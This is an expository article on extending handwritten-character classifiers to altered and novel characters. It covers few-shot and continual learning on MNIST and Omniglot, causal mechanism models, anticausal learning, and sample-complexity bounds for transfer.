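# Extending a classifier to altered and novel characters: few-shot and continual learning as transfer of a shared causal mechanism

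## What the problem is and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a set of classes. Researchers usually train it on many labelled pictures and then measure its accuracy on new pictures of the same kind. Two branches of machine learning go beyond this setup. In few-shot learning, the classifier has to learn new classes from only a handful of labelled examples. In continual learning, data arrive in a sequence, and the classifier has to learn from new data without losing what it learned earlier. Handwritten characters are a common test case for both.

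A user has a classifier trained on upright handwritten digits and wants it to do three more things. The first is to read the same ten digits with the contrast inverted, so that dark ink on a light ground becomes light ink on a dark one. The second is to recognise a letter from an unknown alphabet, given a single drawing of it. The third is to learn fifty more alphabets that arrive one by one, and at the end to recognise all of their characters and still read the digits. An inverted digit is an altered character, which is a known class changed in a way its training pictures did not show. The letter is a novel character, which is a class absent from the original training set. In each case there is a causal reason to expect the old training to help, namely that the same process turns characters into pictures for both old and new inputs.

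### Unseen but labelled

Altered and novel characters are unseen, meaning that the training data contained nothing of their kind, but each has a correct label. An inverted 7 is still a 7, so the classifier already has its label. A novel character belongs to a class that was absent from training, so someone has to provide its label along with one or a few examples.

Ordinary test data are unseen only in the sense that the individual pictures are new. They come from the same distribution as the training pictures, with the same classes and the same sort of writers. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

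Some inputs belong to no class. A smudge has no correct label among the ten digits, and the best response is to reject it. Some few-shot research allows for such inputs, including *Efficient Masked Attention Transformer for Few-Shot Classification and Segmentation* (2025), where a picture may contain none of the available classes. A letter from an unknown alphabet also belongs to no class until the user supplies the labelled drawing, which adds one. Legibility also limits what "correct" can mean. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, people cannot recognise a noticeable share of the digits in an early US Postal Service dataset, and for those pictures "correct" means only what the file records.

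Whether a character is altered or novel depends on the labels as well as the pictures. Rotating a 6 by half a turn makes it a 9. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes a common practice of rotating characters in steps of 90 degrees and counting every rotated version as a new class. Another experiment could count the same rotated picture as an altered version of the original class. Researchers who alter characters therefore have to state which alterations do not change the label.

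### MNIST and Omniglot

Two datasets recur throughout this field. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges made it from a larger collection of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs how. In the first NIST release, Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high school students the test digits, which were much harder to read. A classifier trained on the first group and tested on the second therefore faced a change of distribution. LeCun and colleagues removed this change by mixing the two groups of writers in both the training and test sets, so the MNIST test set is ordinary test data in the sense above.

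They also scaled every digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and placed its centre of gravity in the middle of the frame. This largely removed differences in size and position between writers but kept differences in slant and stroke. A digit moved a few pixels to one side therefore counts as altered, even though a human reader would hardly notice.

Unlike MNIST, Omniglot has many classes and few pictures of each. It contains 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, with 20 drawings per character, while MNIST has roughly 6,000 training pictures per digit. To make Omniglot, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015, *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*) took printed alphabets from omniglot.com and paid people online to copy them with a mouse or trackpad. Some of the scripts are real, such as Hebrew and Korean, and others come from television shows and video games.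 Omniglot also records part of the process that made each picture, which MNIST does not. It stores the pen's position over time, which shows the order and direction of the strokes.

Lake and his co-authors split the alphabets into a background set of 30, whose 964 characters a classifier may learn from in advance, and an evaluation set of 20. They also distinguish a character type, such as the Greek letter beta, from its tokens, which are individual drawings of it. Their broader Omniglot challenge includes tasks other than classification, such as drawing new examples.

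### Few examples, and classes that keep arriving

Researchers usually test few-shot learning with N-way K-shot tasks. The classifier receives K labelled examples of each of N classes and must assign each further picture to one of those classes. The N × K labelled examples form the support set, and the pictures to classify are the queries. With five letters and one drawing of each, the task is 5-way 1-shot, or "one-shot" for short. Researchers draw many such tasks at random and average the accuracy.

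In the classical protocol, as *Connecting Giants* (2025) describes it, the classifier first trains on base classes, none of which are among the novel classes used for testing. The base classes are the source, the setting that supplies plentiful training data, and the novel classes are the target, the setting where the classifier has to work. Large pretrained models have loosened this protocol. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) keeps the N-way K-shot task but skips the training on base classes and relies on what a model has learned from web data. The test classes are then novel only in a weaker sense, because nobody has deliberately kept them out of the web data.

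Omniglot's original task is 20-way, one-shot classification. The classifier gets one drawing of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 drawings by another person, all from one alphabet, so a random guess is right one time in twenty. Many later papers take the candidates from different alphabets instead. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) calls this between-alphabet version simpler, because characters from different scripts are easier to tell apart. Two papers can therefore both report "20-way one-shot accuracy on Omniglot" when one task is easier than the other.

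A classifier can use a labelled example in two ways. In *One-Shot Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Rezende, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) reserve the term one-shot learning for a model that changes after it receives the example. Their own network performs one-shot inference, which means it takes the example as an additional input without changing its parameters. The distinction matters much more for fifty alphabets in a row than for a single letter, because a classifier that keeps nothing from an example needs that example again each time.

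When classes arrive in sequence, the main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities as it trains on new data. The difficulty depends on what the classifier must answer. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three cases on this basis and illustrates them with Split MNIST, which presents the ten digits in five consecutive pairs, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3.

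- In task-incremental learning the classifier is told at test time which batch a picture comes from. Given a 2, it has only to choose between 2 and 3.
- In domain-incremental learning the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change. With Split MNIST the answer might be "even" or "odd" for every batch. Inverted digits that arrive after upright ones, under the same ten labels, fit this description too.
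- In class-incremental learning the classifier must choose among all the classes so far, ten by the end, with no hint about the batch.

Learning the fifty alphabets is a class-incremental problem. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the particular difficulty of such problems is telling apart classes that never appeared together in training. A network that learned to tell 0 from 1 and later 2 from 3 has never compared a 1 with a 2. Alphabets add another difficulty because Latin o and Greek omicron are separate classes that can look identical. No method could reliably separate them from the picture alone, but a task-incremental version, which gives the classifier the name of the alphabet, would remove the ambiguity.

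### The process that produces the picture

To say that old and new pictures share a process, one needs a way to write the process down. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use structural causal models. Such a model has one equation for each variable:

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

PA_i is the set of direct causes of X_i, called its parents, and U_i is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and not the reverse. Each equation describes a mechanism, the part of the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. As a probability distribution, the mechanism is P(X_i | PA_i), and the product of all the mechanisms is the joint distribution of the variables.

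For handwritten digits, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose a diagram with four variables. In words:

character (Y), writing style (Z) and alteration (M) → image (X)

Each variable on the left has its own arrow to the image. The corresponding equation is X := f(Y, Z, M, U), where U might be hand tremor or scanner grain. Normal, unaltered images have M = 0.

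An intervention changes such a system from outside. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, while a soft one changes the variable's function or noise. Both leave the other mechanisms unchanged. Inverting every picture is a hard intervention on M. If a scanner starts tilting pages by random amounts, that is a soft intervention, because M now varies in a new way. Zhang and colleagues count a change to a picture as valid only if it is an intervention on M. They exclude interventions on Y, which would change the correct answer. Their definition therefore covers inverted digits but not the new letter, which is a new value of Y in the diagram.

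In the training data, M may depend on Y. For example, writers might tilt their 7s more than their 0s. If someone sets the tilt independently of the digit, that dependence disappears, and a classifier that used tilt as a clue to the digit will make mistakes.

Schölkopf and colleagues also assume independent mechanisms, meaning that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged and knowing one gives no information about another. Knowing how a scanner tilts a page, for example, should not help us predict how often people write 7s. The assumption applies only to mechanisms, so variables can still depend on each other. The character and the image are strongly dependent, which is what makes reading possible.

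An image's orbit is the set of all versions of it that a family of transformations produces, such as all its rotations. The canonical form is the reference version in that orbit, for example the upright digit, and a method may map the other versions back to it. An output is invariant if it stays the same across the orbit, as the label "7" should when the image rotates. A representation is equivariant if it changes predictably with the input. For instance, a record of the digit's angle should increase by ten degrees when the image rotates by ten degrees.

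A discriminative classifier maps images straight to labels and estimates P(Y | X). A generative classifier instead models how each class produces images, P(X | Y), and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X)

Suppose the only classes are 1 and 7, and someone writing a 1 is twice as likely to produce an ambiguous scrawl as someone writing a 7. If both digits are equally common, the probability that the scrawl is a 7 is one third. If 7s become four times as common as 1s, it rises to two thirds, even though people write each digit the same way as before. A generative classifier has to update only P(Y), whereas a discriminative classifier has learned P(Y | X), which is now out of date. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) recommends the generative approach for digits for this reason. The intention to write a 7 causes the image, so P(X | Y) is the mechanism,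 and it does not depend on how common each digit is.

Not everyone accepts that the label causes the image. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents both this view and the opposite one, in which the image causes the label, as it would if the label were a person's judgement of the picture. For Omniglot, the way the data were collected supports the first view, since each participant was shown a printed character and then drew it. The direction is less clear for a dataset that people labelled afterwards.

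### What "strong generalisation" means

A classifier that reads new MNIST test digits generalises from some samples to others from the same distribution. Statistical theory covers this case well. With enough i.i.d. data, suitable algorithms approach the lowest possible error. Schölkopf and colleagues say it is much harder to generalise from one problem to the next, which is called "horizontal", "strong" or "out-of-distribution" generalisation. The classical guarantees no longer hold once an intervention has changed the distribution.

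Other authors distinguish weak tests from strong ones differently. Rezende and colleagues, whose network draws new versions of a character from one example, withhold three characters from every alphabet in their weak test, so the network has trained on related characters from the same script. In their strong test they withhold whole alphabets, 20 of the 50 in the hardest version and five in the easiest. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) follows this usage and calls its Omniglot split weak because every alphabet appears in training. Even that split could count as strong under the definition of Schölkopf and colleagues, since the test characters are new classes. *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term more loosely, for matching two people's drawings of the same new character.

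In the broad sense, strong generalisation is correct prediction under a changed distribution or on a new problem. This sense is the most useful one for characters because it covers inverted digits as well as new letters. It sets no size for the change, so success on three withheld Greek letters and success on a wholly unfamiliar script can both count, and readers can distinguish them only if the training set is described.

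## Deciding which parts of the process are shared

The diagram of Zhang and colleagues implies a way to split the joint probability of character, style, alteration and image. With lower-case letters for particular values:

p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x | y, z, m)

The first three factors give how often each character, style and alteration occurs. The last is the rendering rule, the probability of an image x given the character y, the style z and the alteration m.

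Suppose someone inverts the contrast of every picture. This replaces p(m) with a distribution that puts all its weight on "inverted". If the mechanisms are independent, the other three factors stay as they were, and a classifier that has learned them can keep them. The label then follows from Bayes' rule, with a sum over the styles and alterations that the classifier cannot see:

p(y | x) ∝ p(y) Σ p(z) p(m) p(x | y, z, m)

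The sum for p(y | x) includes p(m), so p(y | x) generally changes when p(m) does, and a discriminative classifier has no separate part for p(m) that could be updated. p(x | y) also changes, because it averages over the alterations. Only the distribution of the image given all its direct causes stays fixed.

If the alteration in the training data depends on the character, as with the tilted 7s, the third factor for that data is p(m | y). Zhang and colleagues can still use the simple factorisation for the altered pictures, because intervening on m removes the dependence.

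### One pixel and three letters

A simple example has one pixel and two equally common letters, and ignores style. In normal contrast, the pixel is dark with probability 0.9 for an A and 0.2 for a B. Inversion swaps dark and light, so these probabilities become 0.1 and 0.8.

| Letter | Dark in normal contrast | Dark after inversion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 (predicted) |

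In normal contrast, a character with a dark pixel is A with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. After inversion, that probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11. A classifier that answers "A" for dark and "B" for light is right 85% of the time before inversion and 15% after. One rendering rule still covers both cases: a pixel that is dark with probability r in normal contrast is dark with probability 1 − r in inverted contrast.

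The classifier has seen a third letter, C, only in normal contrast, where the pixel is dark with probability 0.7. The rule predicts that the pixel is dark with probability 0.3 in an inverted C. If the three letters are equally common, an inverted picture with a dark pixel is A with probability 0.08, B with probability 0.67 and C with probability 0.25.

This prediction takes more than the factorisation. If p(x | y, z, m) is just a table with an entry for each pair of letter and alteration, the entry for an inverted C is blank. "Invert every letter" and "invert A and B but leave C alone" fit the data equally well. To fill the blank, one has to split rendering into two steps. The character and style first produce a clean image w, and the alteration then acts on w whatever the character was:

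p(x | y, z, m) = Σ p(w | y, z) p(x | w, m)

In *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) start from this two-step picture. They trained networks to undo inversion and other alterations of MNIST digits, and the networks then undid the same alterations of Omniglot letters. The second step was certain to be the same for digits and letters, because the researchers applied it themselves with a program that works on pixels. With real writers and scanners, the second step might differ between digits and letters, so researchers would have to check.

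### Predicting effects and predicting causes

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* distinguishes causal prediction, which goes from cause to effect, from anticausal prediction, which goes from effect to cause. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the difference with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both countries, so a model that predicts temperature from altitude in one country should roughly work in the other. But the two countries have different mixtures of high and low stations, so a model that predicts altitude from temperature has to change. Reading a character is anticausal if the writer's intention caused the image.

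The anticausal rule is more fragile than the causal one because it depends on where writers tend to aim. For example, a writer aims a stroke at a point between 0 and 10, with every point equally likely, and the hand misses by up to 1 in either direction, again uniformly. Under the causal rule, which predicts the mark from the aim, the expected position of the mark is the point aimed at. Under the anticausal rule, which infers the aim from the mark, a mark at 5 suggests an aim of 5, but a mark at 10.5 suggests 9.75, because the writer never aims beyond 10. The anticausal rule therefore bends near the edges of the range, and the bend moves if the writer starts aiming between 0 and 20, even though the causal rule stays the same.

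Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, apply this reasoning to altered and novel characters. They treat a state of the writer's brain as the cause of an image, and the nerve signals and hand movements that put ink on the page as the mechanism. The label 7 covers many such states, including the intention to write a 7 with a bar through it, which may be missing from the training data. The intention to write a G is another input to the same mechanism. A good model of the mechanism may therefore extend to barred 7s and to letters. They stress that independence of mechanisms gives no such assurance for a network that maps images directly to labels.

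They add that a simple process can be hard to invert. For example, adding up a chosen subset of a list of numbers is easy, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding a subset that adds up to a given total. Such examples don't establish that reading characters is hard, and Kilbertus and colleagues accept that recovering only the digit, and not the whole brain state, can be easy.

Their remedy is to check guesses with the forward model. A program goes through the possible causes, renders each one and compares the result with the image. If the model is known and deterministic and the list of causes is finite, this search finds a cause that produces the image whenever one exists. They conclude that such a classifier cannot be fooled. That holds only if no image has two causes with different labels, but some scrawls could be a 1 or a 7.

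The assumption behind all this can be tested with unlabelled data. If the inputs are causes and the outputs effects, the distribution of the inputs contains no information about the mechanism, so extra unlabelled inputs should not help a learner. If the inputs are effects, as images of characters are, unlabelled inputs may help. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* re-analysed published results on learning from partly labelled data. Of the 26 classification datasets, three had inputs that were causes of the class, and unlabelled examples did not significantly reduce error in those. They did help in several datasets where the inputs were effects of the class or shared a hidden cause with it. Among the regression datasets, where the output is a number, error fell in all seven where the inputs were effects (p = 0.0156) and showed no clear change in the nine where they were causes (p = 0.65).

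The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is thin. The authors sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and there are only three causal classification datasets. With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value their two-sided test can give.

### How many parts change at once

Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesise that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors of its causal factorisation, which they call the sparse mechanism shift. Other factorisations of the same distribution lack this property. For example, inverting the contrast changes only p(m) in the causal factorisation, but it changes both factors when the joint distribution of character and image is written as p(x) p(y | x). It also changes the value of every pixel.

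The first NIST release separated Census employees' writing from students' writing. If both groups copied the same mixture of digits onto the same forms, only p(z), the distribution of styles, differed between them. When a shift is this sparse, a classifier built from matching parts has to relearn only one of them, so Schölkopf and colleagues expect it to need fewer new examples.

The hypothesis describes what usually happens, but it has exceptions. If a post office's digit reader is moved to a primary school, for example, the mixture of digits, the handwriting and the paper all change at once. The user can't tell from the hypothesis in advance whether a particular move will be an exception.

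It can also be hard to tell which factor has changed. In the example with only A and B, 55% of pixels are dark in normal contrast. Suppose a user later receives unlabelled pictures in which 45% are dark. Someone may have inverted them all, or the share of As may have fallen from 50% to 36% with no inversion. In the first case a dark pixel means A with probability 0.11, and in the second with probability 0.71. A full image contains far more information than one pixel and would normally show which change had occurred. But the difficulty remains in general, and *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* has to add assumptions about the noise to determine from unlabelled effects whether the cause or the mechanism has changed.

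### A formal definition of independence

The word "independent" cannot have its usual statistical meaning here, because a rendering rule is one fixed object and has no distribution. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, replace statistical dependence with a notion that applies to single objects and rests on compression. To use it for mechanisms, one writes each mechanism as a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program that outputs s on some chosen universal computer. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

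I(s : t) = K(s) + K(t) − K(s, t)

where K(s, t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Two mechanisms are independent if this quantity is zero, so that describing them together saves nothing. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives an equivalent wording: knowing the shortest description of one mechanism does not help to shorten the description of the other.

Suppose the shortest program for how people draw a 7 takes 5,000 bits, and the shortest program for inverting contrast takes 50. If the shortest program for both takes 5,050 bits, the two are independent. An alteration that puts a bar through the stem of every 7 needs a program that locates the stem, which might take 600 bits on its own. The drawing program already contains most of that information, so the shortest program for both might take 5,100 bits instead of 5,600. The drawing and the alteration then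 share 500 bits, so they are not independent.

*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) derives that, in a whole system, neither the other mechanisms nor any earlier causes can further shorten an object's description once we know its direct causes and its own mechanism. For example, if we already know an image's character, style, alteration and rendering rule, learning how common 7s are doesn't let us describe the image more briefly.

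*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) points out that the assumption applies only in the true causal direction. In the reverse direction of the pixel example, the share of dark pixels (0.55) and the probability of A given a dark pixel (0.82) both depend on the share of As and the two rendering probabilities, so both change if As become rarer. In principle, one can therefore infer the cause by choosing the direction with the shorter total description.

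No program can compute K, because doing so would solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) recommends substituting the minimum description length principle, which measures description length within a restricted, computable family of codes. An ordinary compression program can also serve, but it gives only an upper limit on K, so it can miss shared structure. The definition is also imprecise for very simple mechanisms, because its equations hold only up to a constant that depends on the chosen computer. A four-pixel shift to the left and one to the right have much in common, but their descriptions are so short that the constant can hide the similarity. For characters, then, the independence of drawing and scanning cannot simply be measured and has to be assumed from knowledge of how the pictures were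 made.

### Novel characters need a further premise

The classifier already has p(x | y, z, m) for an altered character's correct label y, at least in normal contrast, but it has no such distribution for a novel character. If the labels are just names, the rendering rule is a list with one entry per name. A letter D that was absent from training has no entry, so p(x | D) is undefined however well the classifier has learned A, B and C.

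The way out is to describe characters by something that old and new ones have in common, such as a list of strokes or a template of inked and blank points. Call this description s. The rendering rule then takes s as its input in place of the name:

p(x | y, z, m) = Σ p(s | y) p(x | s, z, m)

The second factor can be the same for every character. Only p(s | y), which links a name to its description, is new for D, and the labelled example has to supply it. Kilbertus and colleagues make a similar point when they say that the label is not the real input to the mechanism.

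The single pixel also illustrates this. Suppose each drawing follows a template in which the pixel is either inked or blank. The pixel comes out dark with probability 0.9 if it is inked in the template and 0.2 if it is blank. It is inked in the template for A and blank in the one for B. C has two common forms, and five in seven writers use the one with the pixel inked, which gives the 0.7 in the table. Suppose also that the pixel is inked in half of all known templates, and that D has only one form.

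The user supplies one drawing of D, in which the pixel is dark. The probability that D's template has ink there is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. The pixel should then be dark in the next drawing of D with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.77, and in an inverted drawing with probability 0.23. One example of D was enough to make the prediction for an inverted D, which the classifier had never seen, because the two rendering probabilities, the share of templates with ink at this point, and the rule for inversion all came from the old characters.

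Learning a new character from a single example also requires that the character fit the old kind of description. Kilbertus and colleagues include this restriction when they write of "similarly structured causes". A model that describes characters as pen strokes may do well on a new cursive script and badly on letters stamped or cut from paper. The example also has to be typical, because an unusual drawing of D gives the wrong template.

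### Where the argument fails

**The alteration can turn one class into another.** A 6 rotated by half a turn looks like a 9. The rendering rule is still correct, and it gives the same image for a rotated 6 and an upright 9. If the two digits are equally common and one picture in ten arrives upside down, an image that looks like a 9 is a rotated 6 with probability 0.1. If half the pictures arrive upside down, the probability is 0.5, and even perfect knowledge of the mechanism can't raise accuracy above chance for these two digits.

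The correct answer also depends on where the labels came from. Schölkopf and colleagues describe three ways to collect a dataset of digits. A writer may be given a list of labels to draw, a writer may choose a digit and record both the drawing and the label, or a second person may label finished images. The rotated 6 is still a 6 under the first two procedures, but the annotator in the third would call it a 9.

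**An alteration can act differently on different classes.** Handwriting from another country might have a bar through the 7 and a long upstroke on the 1, but seeing the barred 7s does not help predict the upstroke. The two-step split of the rendering rule fails here because the second step depends on the character. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for alterations that do not depend on the class, and leave class-dependent ones to future work. Even an operation applied identically to every character can affect classes differently, as when mirroring turns a b into a d but leaves an A unchanged.

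**The data may not reveal the mechanism.** If every training picture is in normal contrast, the data cannot show what inversion does. Even when the data do vary, the causes of the variation may be impossible to separate. Suppose the tilt of a digit is the sum of the writer's slant and the angle of the page. A tilt of 10 degrees could be 10 from the writer and 0 from the page, or 4 and 6, and the images alone are not enough to tell which. The difference matters once someone straightens the pages, because only the writer's slant remains. Schölkopf and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, infinitely many sets of hidden causes reproduce the same i.i.d. data. Pictures of the same writers' digits from several scanners would help, because the writers' slant would stay the same while the page angles changed.

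A user may also start from the wrong causal diagram. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this mistake using artificial data from a known diagram. They gave their model a faulty version, in which some effects of the label appeared as separate causes. The model became less accurate on shifted data but still did better than an ordinary network if the error was not too large.

**A trained network may not contain the mechanism that all characters share.** Training adjusts the network until it labels the training pictures correctly, and many internal arrangements can do that. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish identifying a mechanism from imitating it on the training data. Their argument for generalisation assumes that networks identify mechanisms, which they call an "intuitive belief". Zhang and colleagues found that training an ordinary classifier on digits shifted in one direction made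 it worse at digits shifted in the other, which counts against this belief for such classifiers.

### When people carry categories over

People also have to decide whether what they learned in one causal setting applies in the next. Hagmayer, Meder and colleagues (2011), in *Category Transfer in Sequential Causal Learning*, studied this decision with students in Göttingen. They hypothesized that people keep a set of categories when they believe one unbroken mechanism links the old task to the new one.

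In the first experiment, 40 students saw pictures of molecules that differed in colour and size. In phase one they learned which molecules a mutated gene produced. The gene determined colour for half the students and size for the other half. In phase two all the students saw the same data on which molecules killed cells. Molecules with both critical features always killed cells, those with only one did so half the time, and those with neither never did. The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely new molecules were to kill a cell.

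The test was how students rated molecules with only one critical feature. Students who kept the categories from phase one should rate such a molecule near 75 if it had the feature they had learned about, and near 25 if it had the other one. Students who started afresh should rate both near 50. A second group of 44 students did the same task, except that air pressure rather than a gene had shaped the molecules. The researchers expected people to think that pressure affects only a molecule's surface and that something hidden inside it kills the cell, so no continuous mechanism would link the pressure to the cell's death.

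| First cause | Categories learned in phase one | Rating, critical colour only | Rating, critical size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | Colour | 58.9 | 44.1 |
| Gene | Size | 33.4 | 60.6 |
| Pressure | Colour | 46.9 | 48.7 |
| Pressure | Size | 48.6 | 50.9 |

With the gene, the ratings followed the earlier categories, though they were much less extreme than 75 and 25. With pressure, they stayed close to 50. The pictures and frequencies were identical, so the difference in ratings came from the story about the mechanism.

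The second experiment tested a rival explanation, that people keep categories only when these concern a hidden essence such as DNA. Four groups of 20 students, each given a different account of the mechanism, learned how microbes change single-celled organisms called protozoa, and then which protozoa inflame the spleen. In three accounts, the change that the microbes made also led to the inflammation, and the earlier categories influenced the later ratings. One of these accounts involved only the surface of the protozoa, so transfer did not require a hidden essence. In the fourth account, the microbes changed the DNA but the unaffected surface caused the inflammation. This group showed no significant transfer, which suggests that a hidden essence was not sufficient either.

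The groups were small, and the students learned about the mechanism from instructions, whereas a classifier would have to learn it from data. The tasks also had nothing to do with reading. Still, the results show that people treat a shared mechanism as a reason for transfer, and that this can lead to errors. Molecules with one critical feature actually killed cells half of the time, so the students who relied on their old categories gave less accurate ratings than those who dropped them.

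### Questions to answer before relying on transfer

Someone who wants to use an old classifier on altered or novel characters should be able to answer the following questions.

- Where did the labels come from? If annotators labelled finished images, an alteration that changes how a picture looks to them can change the correct label.
- What has changed: the mixture of characters, the writers, or the treatment of the image? Scanner settings and collection records are better evidence than the unlabelled images, which may fit several explanations.
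- Does the alteration act on the finished picture or through the writer? A scanner setting is likely to treat all characters alike, and a regional handwriting habit is not.
- Does any altered class coincide with another class? One can apply the alteration to samples of every known class and look for matches.
- Did the training data contain the alteration, and for how many classes? If it appeared for only two letters, its effect on a third is a guess based on the simplest rule.
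- Can the classifier's description of characters express the new one? If the model can draw, the user can ask for a copy of the labelled example and see which parts are missing.
- Does the trained network apply the shared step to classes for which it never saw the alteration? Only a test on withheld combinations of class and alteration can answer this.

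## How many labelled examples theory says are needed

If old and new characters share a mechanism, a classifier should need fewer labelled examples of the new ones. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, calculate this reduction for data in which the learner observes every variable and each variable takes one of a few values. Other researchers have derived results for inputs with many numerical components, such as images, under different assumptions about what the old and new tasks share.

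### The difference of two digits

The main example of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim has three digits, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and a label Y that is also a digit. The rule for the label differs between source and target:

source: Y := X₁ − X₂ + U (mod 10)

target: Y := X₃ − X₂ + U (mod 10)

"Mod 10" means the result wraps around, so 3 − 5 gives 8. The noise U is 0 with probability 0.91 and takes each of the other nine values with probability 0.01. An example would be worksheets with three handwritten digits that a digit reader has already recognised. On the old sheets the answer is the first digit minus the second, and on the new sheets it is the third minus the second.

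A classifier that learned the old rule will fail on the new sheets, with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, if the digits are independent and equally common. But the mechanism, a noisy subtraction, is unchanged. A learner that knows which digits enter the subtraction in each setting can therefore estimate a table of P(Y | a, b) from the source, with X₁ as a and X₂ as b, and apply it to the target with X₃ in place of X₁. With enough source data, it is right 91% of the time on the new sheets without any labels from them.

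Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call this case module transportability. It goes beyond the older approach developed in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), which looks for a set of inputs S such that P(Y | S) is the same in every task. If the tasks differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, the direct causes of Y form such a set. The paper proves that predicting from an invariant set is optimal when an adversary chooses the test task. In the subtraction example, however, no informative subset of the three digits has the same relation to Y in both settings.

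Invariant sets have a different problem with handwriting. If reading is anticausal, no pixel is a direct cause of the character, so a classifier restricted to direct causes could rely only on how common each character is.

### What the error rates amount to

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim measure a predictor's loss as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, in units called nats. A predictor that gives each of ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.30 nats. A predictor's excess risk is its average loss minus the lowest average loss any predictor could achieve.

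Suppose there are N labelled source examples and n labelled target examples, each variable has v possible values, and the mechanism takes c inputs. The theory also needs a positivity constant ε. Every combination of inputs and label must have a probability greater than ε in both settings. With high probability, the excess risk is then at most of the following order:

- v^(c+1) / (ε²N) if source and target share the mechanism
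- v^(c+1) / (εn) if they do not

The numerator is the size of the table the learner has to fill, which is 1,000 entries for subtraction. The important difference is in the denominator, which grows with source data if the mechanism is shared, but only with target labels if it is not. Source data are plentiful, so the error is easier to reduce with a shared mechanism.

In the example, if the digits are independent and equally common, each triple has probability 0.001, and the least likely labels have probability 0.01 given the triple. The rarest combination of triple and labels therefore has probability 10⁻⁵, and ε must be below that. With any other distribution of the triples, the rarest combination is even less likely.

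With ε at this limit and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound is 10¹³/N nats with a shared mechanism and 10⁸/n without one. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use 50,000 source examples in their experiments, which gives a shared bound of 200 million nats. The shared bound is lower than the unshared one only when N is more than 100,000 times n, although transfer would help long before that. The authors acknowledge that the bound is loose and treat ε as a constant. The result therefore describes how the bound shrinks as examples are added, and it can't be used to decide how many worksheets to label.

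A standard large-sample approximation gives a more realistic figure for the excess risk, which is the number of free parameters divided by twice the number of examples. The subtraction table has nine free probabilities for each of its 100 input pairs, or 900 in total, so 50,000 source examples give 900/100,000 = 0.009 nats. A set of 100 target examples would supply about one example per pair, which is far too few to estimate the table from scratch.

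### Predictors built from several mechanisms

Sometimes a chain of source mechanisms produces the target label, although no single one does. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call such a chain a circuit. Their example is the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides two given numbers. Suppose the source never computes a GCD but contains steps that compute the maximum, the minimum and the difference of two numbers. Those steps are enough to find one. For 9 and 6, one subtracts the smaller from the larger to get 3, then repeats the procedure with 6 and 3, and again with 3 and 3, where the difference is 0 and the answer is 3.

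If a circuit has m steps after the inputs and s of them match a source mechanism, the bound on the excess risk has the order

s · v^(c+1) / (ε²N) + (m − s) · v^(c+1) / (εn)

If even one step in the target has no match in the source, the error depends on the number of target labels. The two-step rendering of an inverted letter is also a circuit, and if the source contains no inversion, the learner has to estimate that step from the target.

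So far the learner has known the causal graphs and which steps match. If it doesn't, it can split the target data into two halves and search. For every pair of causal graphs and every way of matching steps, it builds a predictor from the source data and the first half. It then keeps the predictor that does best on the second half. For the three-digit worksheets, this means at most 98 predictors, however many values each digit can take.

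The search adds an error of order √(T³ log T / n), where T is the size of the target circuit, including its inputs, and n is the number of target examples. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim conclude that adaptation is fast if the size of the smallest suitable circuit is at most of order n^(1/3). With the constant set to 1, a thousand target examples would allow a circuit of about ten positions, and doubling that size would take eight times as many examples.

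This threshold depends heavily on which steps the source supplies. If the source supplies subtraction, the GCD circuit needs about 3v positions, so the search needs on the order of v³ target examples, no fewer than filling a two-input table from scratch. If the source also supplies the remainder operation, the circuit needs only about 3 log₂ v positions, which for numbers below 1,000 means 30 instead of 3,000.

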